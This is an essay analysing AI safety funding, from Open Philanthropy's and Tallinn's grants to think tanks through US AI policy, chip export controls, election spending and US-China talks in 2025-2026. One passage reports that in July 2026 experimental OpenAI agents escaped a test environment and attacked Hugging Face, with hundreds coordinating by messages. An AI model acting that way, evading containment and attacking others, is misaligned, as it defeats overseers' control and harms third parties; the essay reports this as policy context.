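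The Open Philanthropy figures cover January 2024 to September 2025 and come from Good Ventures' *Grants Database*, its individual grant pages and Open Philanthropy's own list for early 2025. The grants to the Simon Institute and the Safe AI Forum probably fall within this period, because Open Philanthropy lists them beside one from April 2024. For Tallinn's fund, the table covers the 2025 round and the round in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024).

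| Millions of dollars | Open Philanthropy | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
|---|---|---|
| **Washington-centered** | **51.5** | **7.5** |
| RAND | 26.0 | 1.0 |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | 15.4 | 0.8 |
| Center for a New American Security | 8.3 | – |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | – | 2.4 |
| AI Policy Institute | – | 1.8 |
| SeedAI | 1.6 | – |
| Foundation for American Innovation | – | 1.3 |
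| Center for AI Policy | – | 0.3 |
| Institute for Security and Technology | 0.2 | – |
| **Multilateral** | **2.6** | **1.8** |
| Simon Institute | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Safe AI Forum | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| The Future Society | – | 0.4 |
| **Neither** | **20.8** | **10.5** |

Sums may differ slightly because of rounding, and a dash means the count includes no grant. Open Philanthropy gave about $20 to Washington-centered groups for every dollar it gave to multilateral ones, while Tallinn's fund recommended about $4. The Open Philanthropy figures are minimums because the count probably misses some policy grants in Good Ventures' database, which has 2,289 entries across all causes. Starting the count in 2019 would add about $135 million to the Washington side in grants for CSET, RAND, the Center for a New American Security and the Horizon fellowships alone.

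Tallinn's $580,000 for the Safe AI Forum in 2024 makes him a third known donor to the International Dialogues on AI Safety and brings the forum's known grant funding to about $2.2 million.

More than half of the policy money from Tallinn's fund went to 26 groups that are neither security-oriented nor cooperation-oriented. The largest sums went to MIRI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Open Philanthropy also gave the Centre for Long-Term Resilience $5.1 million in August 2024, according to Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Potential Risks from Advanced AI"*. Its other large grants in this category went to the Centre for the Governance of AI and a governance program at Oxford University.

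Some of these classifications could have been different. MIRI wants an international treaty but mostly tries to persuade the public and American politicians. The Oxford China Policy Lab studies US–China relations for readers in several countries. If both counted as multilateral, the ratio for Tallinn's fund would fall from about 4 to 1.7. For Open Philanthropy, the hardest cases are the Oxford governance program and Global Shield, which lobbies several governments about catastrophes of all kinds. Counting both as multilateral would cut the ratio from about 20 to 5. Even under the classification most favorable to multilateral work, Washington-focused work still receives much more than multilateral work from Open Philanthropy, but not much more from Tallinn's fund.

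Sorting grants by audience also hides what the money was for. Open Philanthropy gave the Center for a New American Security $101,187 for a working group of American, Russian, Chinese and European experts, who were to spend 18 months looking for ways to prevent miscalculation between countries with military AI. The grant predates the table, but the rule would have classed it as Washington money, even though it was plainly for cooperation.

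Undisclosed grants are a bigger uncertainty. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 overview of donors, relies on Coefficient Giving's public grants, and its author doesn't know the total of the undisclosed ones. Coefficient Giving committed $519 million to AI work in 2024 and 2025, and the table accounts for about a seventh of that. Much of the rest was for technical research. Undisclosed grants to multilateral groups would have to total about $49 million, nearly 19 times the known amount, to make the funder's two categories equal. Organizations as small as the Safe AI Forum would have had trouble spending that much.

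Undisclosed donors may also have funded work in Washington. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places experts in government, received $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable in 2024, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Both run donor-advised funds, so their tax filings list the grants but not the donors behind them. (One filing gives the purpose of the $7.5 million as "health".) Forbes India reported that most of Moskovitz and Tuna's giving flows through Good Ventures and donor-advised funds, so some of Horizon's $10.9 million may be theirs, but this is a guess.

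### The other Washington grantees

Open Philanthropy at first made only small grants to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the defense think tank that published Danzig's *Technology Roulette*. These included money for Danzig's outreach and $116,744 in October 2020, recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — AI and Security Projects* (2020). In July 2022 Open Philanthropy began a three-year grant that came to $5,149,398 after a revision in 2024, according to Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance*. In June 2025 it gave another $8,324,325 over three years for an "AI Security and Stability Program", which raised its support from about $1.7 million a year to $2.8 million.

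Good Ventures describes the two large grants in the same words, as support for work on AI policy and governance, and mentions neither China nor a preferred policy. The word "stability" in the new program's name suggests an interest in avoiding an accidental war, but CNAS could pursue that goal through better American defenses or agreements with Beijing.

Horizon pays people with expertise in AI and other technologies to work temporarily in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. It received its tax exemption in 2022. According to Granted AI's list of its funders, Good Ventures gave it $11.8 million in general support in 2023, far more than the other foundations listed gave combined. The Packard Foundation, also on the list, gave $75,000 in 2024 and funds the dialogues with Chinese scientists as well.

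A donor to Horizon has little say over what its fellows do. The office that takes a fellow sets the work, so one fellow may help a senator tighten export controls while another prepares a diplomat for talks with China. Horizon can still affect policy through its choice of fellows. If most of them think AI could cause a catastrophe, more offices will hear that opinion, though each office still decides what to do about it.

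The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) grew out of Rethink Priorities, a research charity that still receives some of its grants for it. It grew very fast on Open Philanthropy's money:

- $3,011,895 in January 2024 for salaries and other costs (Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* (2024))
- $828,049 in April 2024 for the same purposes (Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (April 2024)*)
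- $11,510,081 over two years in April 2025 for general support (Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)*)

The last of these is worth about $5.8 million a year, twice the annual rate of the new CNAS grant. Good Ventures describes IAPS as working on AI standards, international governance and "compute governance", which means regulating AI through the chips it runs on. Research on how smugglers move chips to China can help tighten export controls or design inspections for a treaty, so IAPS's work can serve both camps.

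Tallinn's fund has also backed the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank. The fund recommended grants of $189,000 in late 2023, $518,000 in 2024 and $777,000 in 2025. People who want a treaty have a practical reason to welcome this money. The Senate needs a two-thirds majority to approve one, which requires votes from both parties, and Republicans may be more willing to listen to a group that shares their politics.

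### Donors in common

Open Philanthropy regularly donated to FLI before Buterin's gift made FLI rich. It lists six grants totaling $1,912,000, starting with $1,186,000 to reduce the risks of AI and ending with $176,000 in general support in 2020. The first grant is probably the $1 million donation that, according to Forbes India, began Moskovitz and Tuna's giving on AI.

Open Philanthropy's grants to FLI stopped at about the time of Buterin's gift, and that gift was reason enough for a donor to stop giving. FLI called for a pause in a letter more than two years after the last grant, so a disagreement over the pause can't explain why the funding ended. The grants also aren't evidence that Open Philanthropy shared FLI's later politics, since FLI was then best known for paying academics to do safety research.

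In the second half of 2023, FLI and Tallinn used the same panel of six evaluators to choose grants. FLI's grants went to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience ($769,000), The Future Society ($365,000), the Oxford China Policy Lab ($252,000) and AI Impacts, a forecasting group ($162,000) (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). None of the four is a Washington think tank. Tallinn, but not FLI, funded the Foundation for American Innovation and the team at Rethink Priorities that became IAPS.

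Each funder decided separately how much to trust each evaluator, and a funder may skip an organization because the other is already paying for it. The lack of FLI grants to the groups closest to American power therefore doesn't show that FLI turned them down. FLI has since funded work in Washington, including through its 2024 grants to the Federation of American Scientists and Encode.

The same announcement included grants from Lightspeed, a program that Tallinn also funded. Holly Elmore's campaign for a moratorium on AI development received $88,900, and PauseAI and another moratorium project received a total of $50,000. In the same half-year, Tallinn therefore funded both a think tank that promotes American innovation, which received $189,000, and people who wanted to halt American AI development, who received $138,900.

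Longview Philanthropy also supports both kinds of work, but with other donors' money. Open Philanthropy gave it about $16 million in 2024, and Tallinn's fund recommended $522,000 that year, all on the advice of the Main Track evaluators. Longview has paid for US–China discussions and helped start work on hardware-enabled mechanisms, which could help American officials enforce export controls or help treaty inspectors check that nobody is training a forbidden model.

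The table leaves out Longview because Longview makes grants on many subjects and its donors can't tell in advance where each dollar will go. This also makes a donor's beliefs a weaker guide to how the money is spent. A donor who cares about nuclear weapons may help pay for AI talks with China, and if Longview's staff change their minds about China, the use of that money will change without the donor deciding anything.

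### A few large successes

Open Philanthropy's "hits-based" tolerance of failure favors a varied portfolio of policy grants, since nobody knows which idea Congress or Beijing will take up. A critic could answer that policy grants, unlike grants for drug research, can undermine each other, because two groups may spend their money persuading the same officials of opposite things.

Suppose a grant gives a group a 5% chance of winning a policy worth 100 points to the funder. The grant is worth 5 points, and grants to two groups with unrelated aims are worth 10. If the groups oppose each other, each might reduce the other's chance to 3%. The two grants are then worth 6 points together, so the second adds only 1. If the funder instead believes that one of the policies would do 100 points of harm, the two grants together are worth nothing, and it would have done better to fund only the group it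 agrees with.

Two of Tallinn's grantees, MIRI and the Center for AI Safety, disagree about a treaty to halt AI development. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, and his co-authors rejected a moratorium in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They thought armed forces would want the capabilities that were supposed to trigger a halt, and that governments would cheat on a treaty that wasn't backed by verification and a threat of force. They preferred deterrence by sabotage. MIRI published its draft treaty eight months later.

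Over the two rounds in the table, Tallinn's fund recommended about $1.7 million for MIRI and $3.8 million for the Center for AI Safety and its lobbying arm. The grants were for general support, so Tallinn wasn't specifically funding either side of the argument. But a congressional aide who met both groups could have heard from one that a treaty was unenforceable and from the other that it was the only safe policy. On that question, the rival explanation is right, and the fund was supporting groups that worked against each other.

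The two groups are closer on how to enforce a policy. Hendrycks wants governments to know what their rivals' largest AI projects are doing, and MIRI's inspectors would need to know much the same. MIRI's draft also addresses part of his objection by including inspections and allowing members to use force as a last resort. Research on finding hidden data centers would help with both plans, and a funder who paid both groups to do it would lose little because of their disagreement. The hits-based argument is therefore much stronger for research than for lobbying.

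### Uncertainty about what works

In its call for governance proposals, reproduced by Granted AI, Coefficient Giving says it expects many strong applicants to hold views that "differ significantly" from those of most of its AI staff, who also disagree with one another. Open Philanthropy's earlier call covered six areas, including policy development and international governance, so applicants could propose either security-oriented or cooperation-oriented work.

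Zvi Mowshowitz, who has evaluated applications for Tallinn, by contrast advises donors not to fund an organization that advocates what they think is bad policy, and to rely on their own judgment of what is bad, not his. A fund whose evaluators each follow this advice can still end up with a mixed portfolio, even though none of them was hedging.

The 2025 figures partly fit that description. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list, the Simon Institute's $400,000 came entirely from the Main Track and The Future Society's $336,000 entirely from the Freedom Track. But the Freedom Track, a panel of three people, also supplied most of the money for MIRI, which campaigns for a treaty, and for IAPS and RAND, two security-minded think tanks. The published totals don't show whether the panelists disagreed or whether at least one of them thought both kinds of work could reduce the risk.

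A funder that is unsure about a treaty has good reason to support both of the groups that disagree about it, if officials learn something from the argument. MIRI's draft is more specific about inspections and force than a general call for a halt, and anyone who read the earlier criticism can now check whether those provisions would work. Funding both groups makes less sense once the funder has formed an opinion or the groups have stopped answering each other. The money then mostly pays for more advocacy, and the better-funded group may win for reasons unrelated to the merits of its policy.

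Uncertainty alone doesn't explain the 20-to-1 ratio of security-oriented to cooperation-oriented funding in Open Philanthropy's portfolio. A funder equally unsure about both approaches would probably divide its money more evenly. Costs explain some of the difference, because a four-day meeting of scientists is much cheaper than a think tank with dozens of staff. Few organizations work on dialogue, and Chinese law makes it hard to fund more of them inside China. Even so, Open Philanthropy gave IAPS more than four times as much in one grant as the Simon Institute and the Safe AI Forum received together.

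### Security experts and international agreements

The most ambitious argument for a mixed portfolio is that the two kinds of grantee depend on each other. Scientists in a dialogue learn what Chinese experts would accept. Defense specialists work out whether inspectors could verify it and tell the Pentagon, which might dismiss the same advice from a peace group. Senators worried about cheating are more likely to trust a treaty if people who have spent years studying Chinese technology say the inspections would work.

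Open Philanthropy has given a more limited version of this reason. Its *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* listed grants to CSET and the Wilson Center, another Washington research body, as a way to give governments better advice on subjects such as competition between great powers. Such advice could help governments reach an agreement, but it could just as well help them compete more effectively, as CSET's work on chips did.

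The CNAS working group is the best example of the division of labor, because an organization known to the Pentagon brought Chinese and Russian experts into a discussion of military AI. RAND's research on verification would also be useful to a negotiator. Both projects are small compared with the two organizations' other work. The published descriptions of the large CNAS and IAPS grants include no requirement to take the results of any dialogue to American officials, which the dialogue organizations have been least able to do themselves.

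The disagreement between the Center for AI Safety and MIRI is a harder case for this argument. Hendrycks had the access to security circles that a treaty campaign lacks, and he used it to argue that a moratorium would fail. He had also signed the Shanghai statement calling for red lines that governments could verify, so he doesn't object to every agreement. A funder can support people with credibility in security circles, but those people will decide for themselves which agreements to recommend.

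## How funders and grantees responded to the US policy of AI dominance, 2025–2026

On his first day back in office, January 20, 2025, President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI. Three days later he signed an order that made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and he gave officials 180 days to write an AI Action Plan. Funders who had paid for access to the government now faced an administration that disliked the phrase "AI safety".

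### The change of policy

Vice President JD Vance explained the new outlook at an international AI summit in Paris on February 11. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration, which China signed.

In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The institute had tested advanced models under voluntary agreements with companies. CAISI continued this testing, with an emphasis on hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and weaknesses in foreign AI systems.

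The administration published its plan, *Winning the Race*, in July. It wanted faster construction of data centers, fewer rules, and exports of complete American AI systems to friendly countries. It also wanted research on how to understand and control AI models, tests of frontier models for national security dangers, screening of synthetic DNA orders, and ways to check where exported chips are. Safety groups had asked for most of these. The main loss was the requirement in Section 4 of Biden's order that companies report their training runs and safety tests.

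### New words and old requests

The White House asked the public for suggestions and had received more than 10,000 by mid-March 2025. One way to tell whether an organization changed its position or only its language is to ask whether an official who granted its request would do anything different.

FLI changed its language a great deal. In its 2023 letter, it had worried about losing control of civilization. Now it asked Trump to protect the presidency from loss of control, keep AI free of ideological agendas and protect American workers from replacement. These phrases suited a Republican White House, but FLI used the first to ask for compulsory off-switches and a moratorium on systems that people might be unable to control. Agreeing to this would have meant stopping some of the same projects that FLI had wanted to pause in 2023, possibly for much longer than the six months it requested then.

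CSET had less need to reframe its work to fit the dominance policy. It recommended supporting research, strengthening the AI workforce, protecting American technology from illicit transfer and promoting an open, competitive industry, while also addressing risks. It had worked on most of these subjects since 2019.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is harder to classify. Its funder had described its subjects as standards, international governance and the regulation of AI through chips. IAPS organized its advice to the White House around building trust in American AI, denying adversaries advanced chips, and tracking what new systems can do. The advice still covered standards and chips, but international governance did not have its own heading. IAPS may have changed its position, or it may have left out a request it expected the White House to refuse, which it could still make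 in another document.

Testing and chip controls survived the change of government best because officials could justify both as security measures. CSET's and IAPS's advice on China was mainly to keep technology away from it. CSET had taken the same approach to chips before 2021.

Open Philanthropy kept funding policy work in Washington, and its larger grants to security institutions in 2025 were probably an expansion of its existing work rather than a change in direction. It gave RAND and IAPS about $17.3 million in 2024, and it gave those two and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) $32.3 million between April and September 2025. Its commitments to AI work of all kinds roughly doubled between the two years, and most of the 2025 money was for grants lasting two or three years.

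### The dispute over chips for China

People inside and outside the administration disagreed about what dominance required, so rewording couldn't settle the argument about selling chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, thought the United States would lead if the world ran on American chips. On this view, Chinese developers who buy from Nvidia write their software for its chips, Huawei loses customers, and Nvidia earns more money for research. His opponents thought that Chinese developers lacked computing power more than anything else, and that every good chip sold to them would therefore shrink the American lead.

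In April 2025 Trump's officials stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip the company had weakened to comply with export controls. They allowed the sales again that summer in return for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump agreed to sales of the H200, a much stronger chip, for a 25% share.

The safety-funded groups that took a public side mostly wanted tighter chip controls. In June 2025 CNAS published a study of chip smuggling by Erich Grunewald of IAPS and Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank that Open Philanthropy has funded. They estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The Institute for Progress later argued against the H200 sales as well. ControlAI and the sponsors of the American ban bill also want chip controls, as leverage for a treaty. The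 organizers of scientific dialogues had good reason to keep quiet because they need Chinese partners.

These think tanks were therefore using the language of competition against an administration that used it too. Trump had moved away from the chip policy that several of them had helped develop under Biden, and they had not moved closer to him on the issue.

By late 2026 the dispute was about chips that never enter China. A Chinese company can rent Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center and train a model on them without importing anything. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. If the estimate is right, ending remote access completely would reduce China's capacity at the end of 2026 by a quarter, less whatever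 it could replace.

On November 16 the Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict such rentals. Huang had resigned the week before, amid scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company under criminal investigation in the United States. In *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026), NPR said it had not verified the claims about the relationship and quoted Megaspeed as saying its business was lawful.

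A data center anywhere in the world now needs a license for its chips if it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at 12 million units of "TPP" (a measure of computing performance), or roughly 750 H100 or H200 chips. Linked data centers count together toward the limit. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licenses, except for some chips going to American companies.

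On the assumptions used earlier for MIRI's draft treaty, 750 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations, the treaty's limit, in about 39 days, but would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶. The new rule therefore still permits training that MIRI would ban, but makes it impractical to train a frontier model at a single site that stays below the threshold. A Chinese company could rent slightly less than the limit at each of several unlinked sites, though training one model across them would be slow and awkward.

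Congress may go further. According to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), the House has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and senators are considering chip tracking and closer alignment with allies' restrictions. The people writing these measures had access to the think tanks' research, but the scandal at Nvidia gave the administration a more immediate reason to act.

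Four days after the rule, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under license, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them while they tried to build their own (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). If he is right, the sales have done little to make China dependent on Nvidia or to increase China's computing power, and neither side's argument from 2025 has held up very well.

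### Money in elections

The fight over AI regulation also moved into the 2026 congressional elections. Much of the money on the safety side passes through Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) organization that funds three super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on campaign advertising. One is nonpartisan, one supports Democrats and one supports Republicans.

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million on the condition that it not use the money to influence federal elections. Public First Action also sent at least $5.5 million to the super PACs, so that money must have come from other donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticizes the group for keeping those donors' names secret while demanding more openness from AI companies. Anthropic's gift can still help the election spending indirectly, because it can pay for polling and educational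 events and leave more of the other donors' money for elections.

Six people gave directly to the super PACs, which had to disclose their names. One was Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic. The largest donor of the six, Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave $500,000. He told Transformer that he wanted to counteract the AI industry's political spending.

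He was referring mainly to Leading the Future, a super PAC that launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Its backers include Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gives in a personal capacity. OpenAI says it is staying out of the elections. Leading the Future names all its donors, but it also funds its own 501(c)(4), Build American AI, which doesn't.

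ChinaTalk predicts that Western philanthropy for AI safety will pass $1 billion a year by 2027, once Anthropic and OpenAI go public and their employees can sell their shares. It also names Project Tailwind, a Coefficient Giving initiative, as part of an expansion that could allow much more ambitious safety work.

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, fears that Washington can't absorb the new money. He argues in *The Flood* that only a few safety groups have experienced lobbyists, respected super PACs and contacts in Congress, so newly rich AI employees will give to those few or to nobody. If all the money goes to one small group, it will all fund that group's tactics. Opponents will find it easy to attack, and politicians may decide that AI is too dangerous a subject to discuss.

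Leicht's main example is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. It would adopt a federal version of the strongest state laws on frontier AI and give CAISI more money and authority. In return, it would override many state laws on AI development. Prominent safety groups rejected the trade. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which Leicht connects to Public First's network, ran advertisements against Trahan that attacked the override of state laws but did not mention the draft's safety provisions.

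Leicht thinks the groups made two bets. They expected a better deal later, as public concern grew. They had also joined a very broad alliance to defend state laws, and the alliance would not accept this deal. He considers both bets reasonable but worries that nearly the whole movement has made them together. A member of Congress who cares about safety but disagrees with the alliance on another issue may conclude that proposing a compromise brings only hostile advertising.

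Leicht admits that he liked the draft and that it would probably have failed anyway. He proposes a wider range of advocacy groups and super PACs, including some that could reach Republicans the current ones can't. Donors might then fund efforts to persuade the same representative both to support a bill and to oppose it. As with other opposing grants, this makes sense only while donors are unsure which bargain is best.

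### The charge of a coordinated network

David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to win regulations that would favor the company. A year later, The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, claimed that effective altruists had run a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown. Many AI safety donors and researchers have belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers.

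The article links foundations, nonprofits, super PACs and researchers through grants, former jobs, online forum accounts and personal relationships. Some of these connections are sound. FLI's 2024 tax return confirms that it funded Encode, which helped organize an open letter calling for a slowdown, and public records show that Coefficient Giving and Tallinn's fund support many of the same organizations.

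Other claims are inaccurate. The newspaper says that Tallinn leads FLI, but he is one of its five directors, and Anthony Aguirre is its president and chief executive. It traces money from Anthropic through Public First to the Jobs and Democracy PAC, but Anthropic barred the use of its gift in federal elections. It also says that Obernolte and Representative Ted Lieu accepted donations from Anthropic, but companies may not give to federal candidates, so the money must have come from employees or a political committee.

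Obernolte is also unlikely to have been part of the alleged conspiracy, because he co-wrote the draft that the safety groups rejected, and one of those groups ran advertisements against his co-author.

The newspaper links Guidelight AI Standards, the other nonprofit behind the open letter, to the former cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. One of Guidelight's leaders was a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's foundation. But the director worked there in 2024 and 2025, after the foundation had collapsed in November 2022. Open Philanthropy's $16 million grant to Longview in 2024 is better evidence of who funded Longview's work while he was there.

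The timing of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is the newspaper's best evidence of planning. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he announced his resignation online, and an Encode lawyer shared the announcement within 15 minutes. Coxon had obviously arranged the interview beforehand, as people who resign in protest often do, and the lawyer may have known about it too. Neither would show that a funder planned anything or that Coxon didn't mean what he wrote.

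People who share funders, employers and friends hear about each other's plans and often help, so much of this pattern would exist without central direction. Members of the supposed network also often disagree in public. Although its main funder is Coefficient Giving, Transformer attacked the secrecy around a safety super PAC's donors. The Center for AI Safety and MIRI have both received money from Tallinn's fund but disagree about a treaty.

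In his newsletter, thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz answers a related charge, that warnings about AI are marketing or an attempt to capture regulators. He writes that AI companies discourage employees from speaking about existential risk, which would be strange if they wanted to spread fear. This is a fair reply to the claim about companies, but it doesn't answer the complaint that a few donors pay for a large part of the advocacy. That complaint is true, even without a conspiracy.

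### The incidents and the calls to slow down

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Stanford Review reported that more than 1,200 agents plotted the escape, but METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI published its own technical report on the incident, so the evidence for the basic facts doesn't come only from investigators with ties to safety funders.

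About 1,300 employees of American frontier AI companies then signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter published on July 28 that asked the government to slow automated AI development. The employees sought government action from the start, whereas FLI's 2023 letter had called for a government moratorium only if companies didn't quickly agree to a verifiable pause. Government action would bind competing American companies alike, but the letter left open what Chinese developers would do.

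In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation with other countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Altman and Musk supported the essay, and some Chinese commentators dismissed it.

By the test used above, Amodei had changed his position on speed. A government that followed his 2024 essay would have helped democracies scale up quickly, while one that followed the new essay would help limit how fast they scaled up. He may not have changed his mind about China, since American companies can agree on a pace and still want to stay ahead of it.

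The events especially helped MIRI, which had spent years trying to interest lawmakers in a ban on superintelligence. Representative Greg Casar, who now wants such a ban, had already taken up MIRI's argument from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by its researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares said that when he came to Washington to meet one representative, about six dropped in to ask how much time was left and what they should do. A few years earlier, a donor who wanted that kind of access would probably have funded a think tank staffed by former officials.

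Mowshowitz also relays an observer's account of a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents. The witnesses included the president of METR and Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, another testing group. The observer, who sympathized with the witnesses' cause, thought the senators worried about falling behind China but wanted to stop rogue AI even if it meant moving more slowly. One senator argued that there wasn't really a race because China's government would never let such systems operate out of control. Another thought China didn't care about human life.

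The pollster David Shor found that large majorities in both parties supported immediate government action on AI, even after his questions reminded people of the risk from China. But voters ranked AI only 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime. Mowshowitz doubted that opinion had shifted as much as the polls suggested.

Published grants are too recent to show much effect, so the main evidence of the funders' response is what they and their grantees ask for. FLI became more demanding in September, when Aguirre called for licenses before development begins. Coefficient Giving has shown no comparable sign of starting to fund campaigns for a halt. But if it stayed away from slowdown campaigns partly to protect its grantees' reputations in Washington, that reason weakened once more than a thousand industry employees and the head of Anthropic had asked for a slower pace.

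### The official talks with China

Meanwhile, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first dialogue on AI between US and Chinese officials during a round of trade negotiations in the United States, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported on September 24, citing China's commerce ministry. Two days later, after Xi Jinping's state visit, the two governments announced that they would hold another AI dialogue in November and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

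The United States and China couldn't agree on a name for their AI dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The White House used this name because Trump had ordered the government to use "super intelligence" for AI in general. China called it a dialogue on artificial intelligence. Under Trump's order, an American official who talks about superintelligence may only mean a chatbot or a drone, which makes it harder to tell whether the talks cover the dangers that FLI and MIRI have in mind.

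Placing the dialogue inside trade negotiations also risks making safety measures part of the bargaining over tariffs. The two subjects overlap in Bessent's job. He leads the American side of the talks, and the Commerce Department said his department and the National Security Council had directed the writing of the November chip rule. The rule came out on the day Trump left for Asia to meet Xi.

In a speech on November 10, Bessent said the United States and China would keep competing but had to reduce risks and misunderstandings. He expected the dialogue to cover testing methods and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If officials compare testing methods, they could use the technical work that funders already pay for at RAND and in the scientists' dialogues.

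Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the following week. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation that uses AI. This commitment is broader than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included it. Nobody has said publicly what counts as a major operation or as involvement. Danzig's old objection also applies, since a person who approves a machine's recommendation under pressure may have little control over the decision.

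At the Asia-Pacific summit in the same city, Trump called superintelligence "almost completely good" but said "we have to watch it". He has also rejected any "globalist regulation" of it, so the dialogue seems unlikely to lead soon to the kind of treaty MIRI wants.

It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, said both sides had confirmed the date as November 27. On November 24, after the Shenzhen summit, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round as set for that month. There is no confirmed account of a meeting on the 27th.

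On December 1, China's commerce ministry condemned the remote-access rule as an attempt to suppress the country's AI development, according to 蕭 in *商務部：美「商業風險提示」顛倒黑白 對中國法規污蔑抹黑*. It also complained about sanctions and telecommunications restrictions, and demanded that Washington stop all these measures. Gilad Abiri, who wrote the Caixin article, had suggested a narrower subject for the next talks, namely what developers must do before they release a system.

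## Does the competition framing help or hurt safety policy?

Samm Sacks told Transformer it is an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. If she is right, safety advocates have a strong reason to mention China when they want a law or a budget, but companies that want fewer laws can do the same.

### What the framing can win

Senior officials were thinking about China whether or not safety advocates mentioned it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a January 2025 passage in which Axios reporters recalled that every private conversation they had about AI with President Biden's top officials came back to China. The reporters said the officials had some concern for ethics, misinformation and lost jobs, but cared far more about keeping China behind. An adviser who talked to them only about accidents would have had less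 of their attention.

The framing also helps protect particular measures. A general who has never worried about superintelligence can still see why China shouldn't be able to steal a model's weights. A security rationale helped federal testing of frontier models survive the change of administration in 2025, though it gave the testers no power over a company that refused testing.

A more ambitious claim is that a lead gives a country more time. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". Anthropic makes a related case with two scenarios for 2028. In one, democracies have a commanding lead because policymakers tightened chip controls and disrupted distillation (training a model on a better model's answers). In the other, China is close behind, which Anthropic considers destabilizing.

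A lead over China allows for more caution only if someone can decide to use it that way. A company that is a year ahead of its nearest Chinese rival but three weeks ahead of its nearest American one can't stop for six months without losing its place. A passage in *The three main doctrines* describes the real race to AGI as one between mostly American companies. If that's right, chip controls won't lead to more caution without an agreement or a law that also slows the American companies. Amodei's September 2026 essay asked for both chip controls and coordination within the industry, which makes it a more complete version of the argument than Aschenbrenner's.

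### What it can cost

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) make the fullest recent case against racing in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They think the United States could lose the race, provoke a war, or build something nobody can control.

Their argument about war doesn't require superintelligence. A race encourages armed forces to automate more decisions, which leaves leaders less time to think in a crisis. Governments can't count each other's AI capabilities the way they could count missiles, so both sides may enter a confrontation expecting to win. A government that thinks its rival is about to pull permanently ahead may prefer to fight early. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is also the most likely place for such a war to start.

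Rendall and colleagues also reply to Aschenbrenner. His plan assumes that China won't attack before the United States reaches superintelligence, and that Washington could then intimidate or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable consequences. It also assumes that Washington would want to spend its lead on safety, and they doubt that the Trump administration would. This last doubt is the most damaging, because the case for a lead depends on how the United States would use it.

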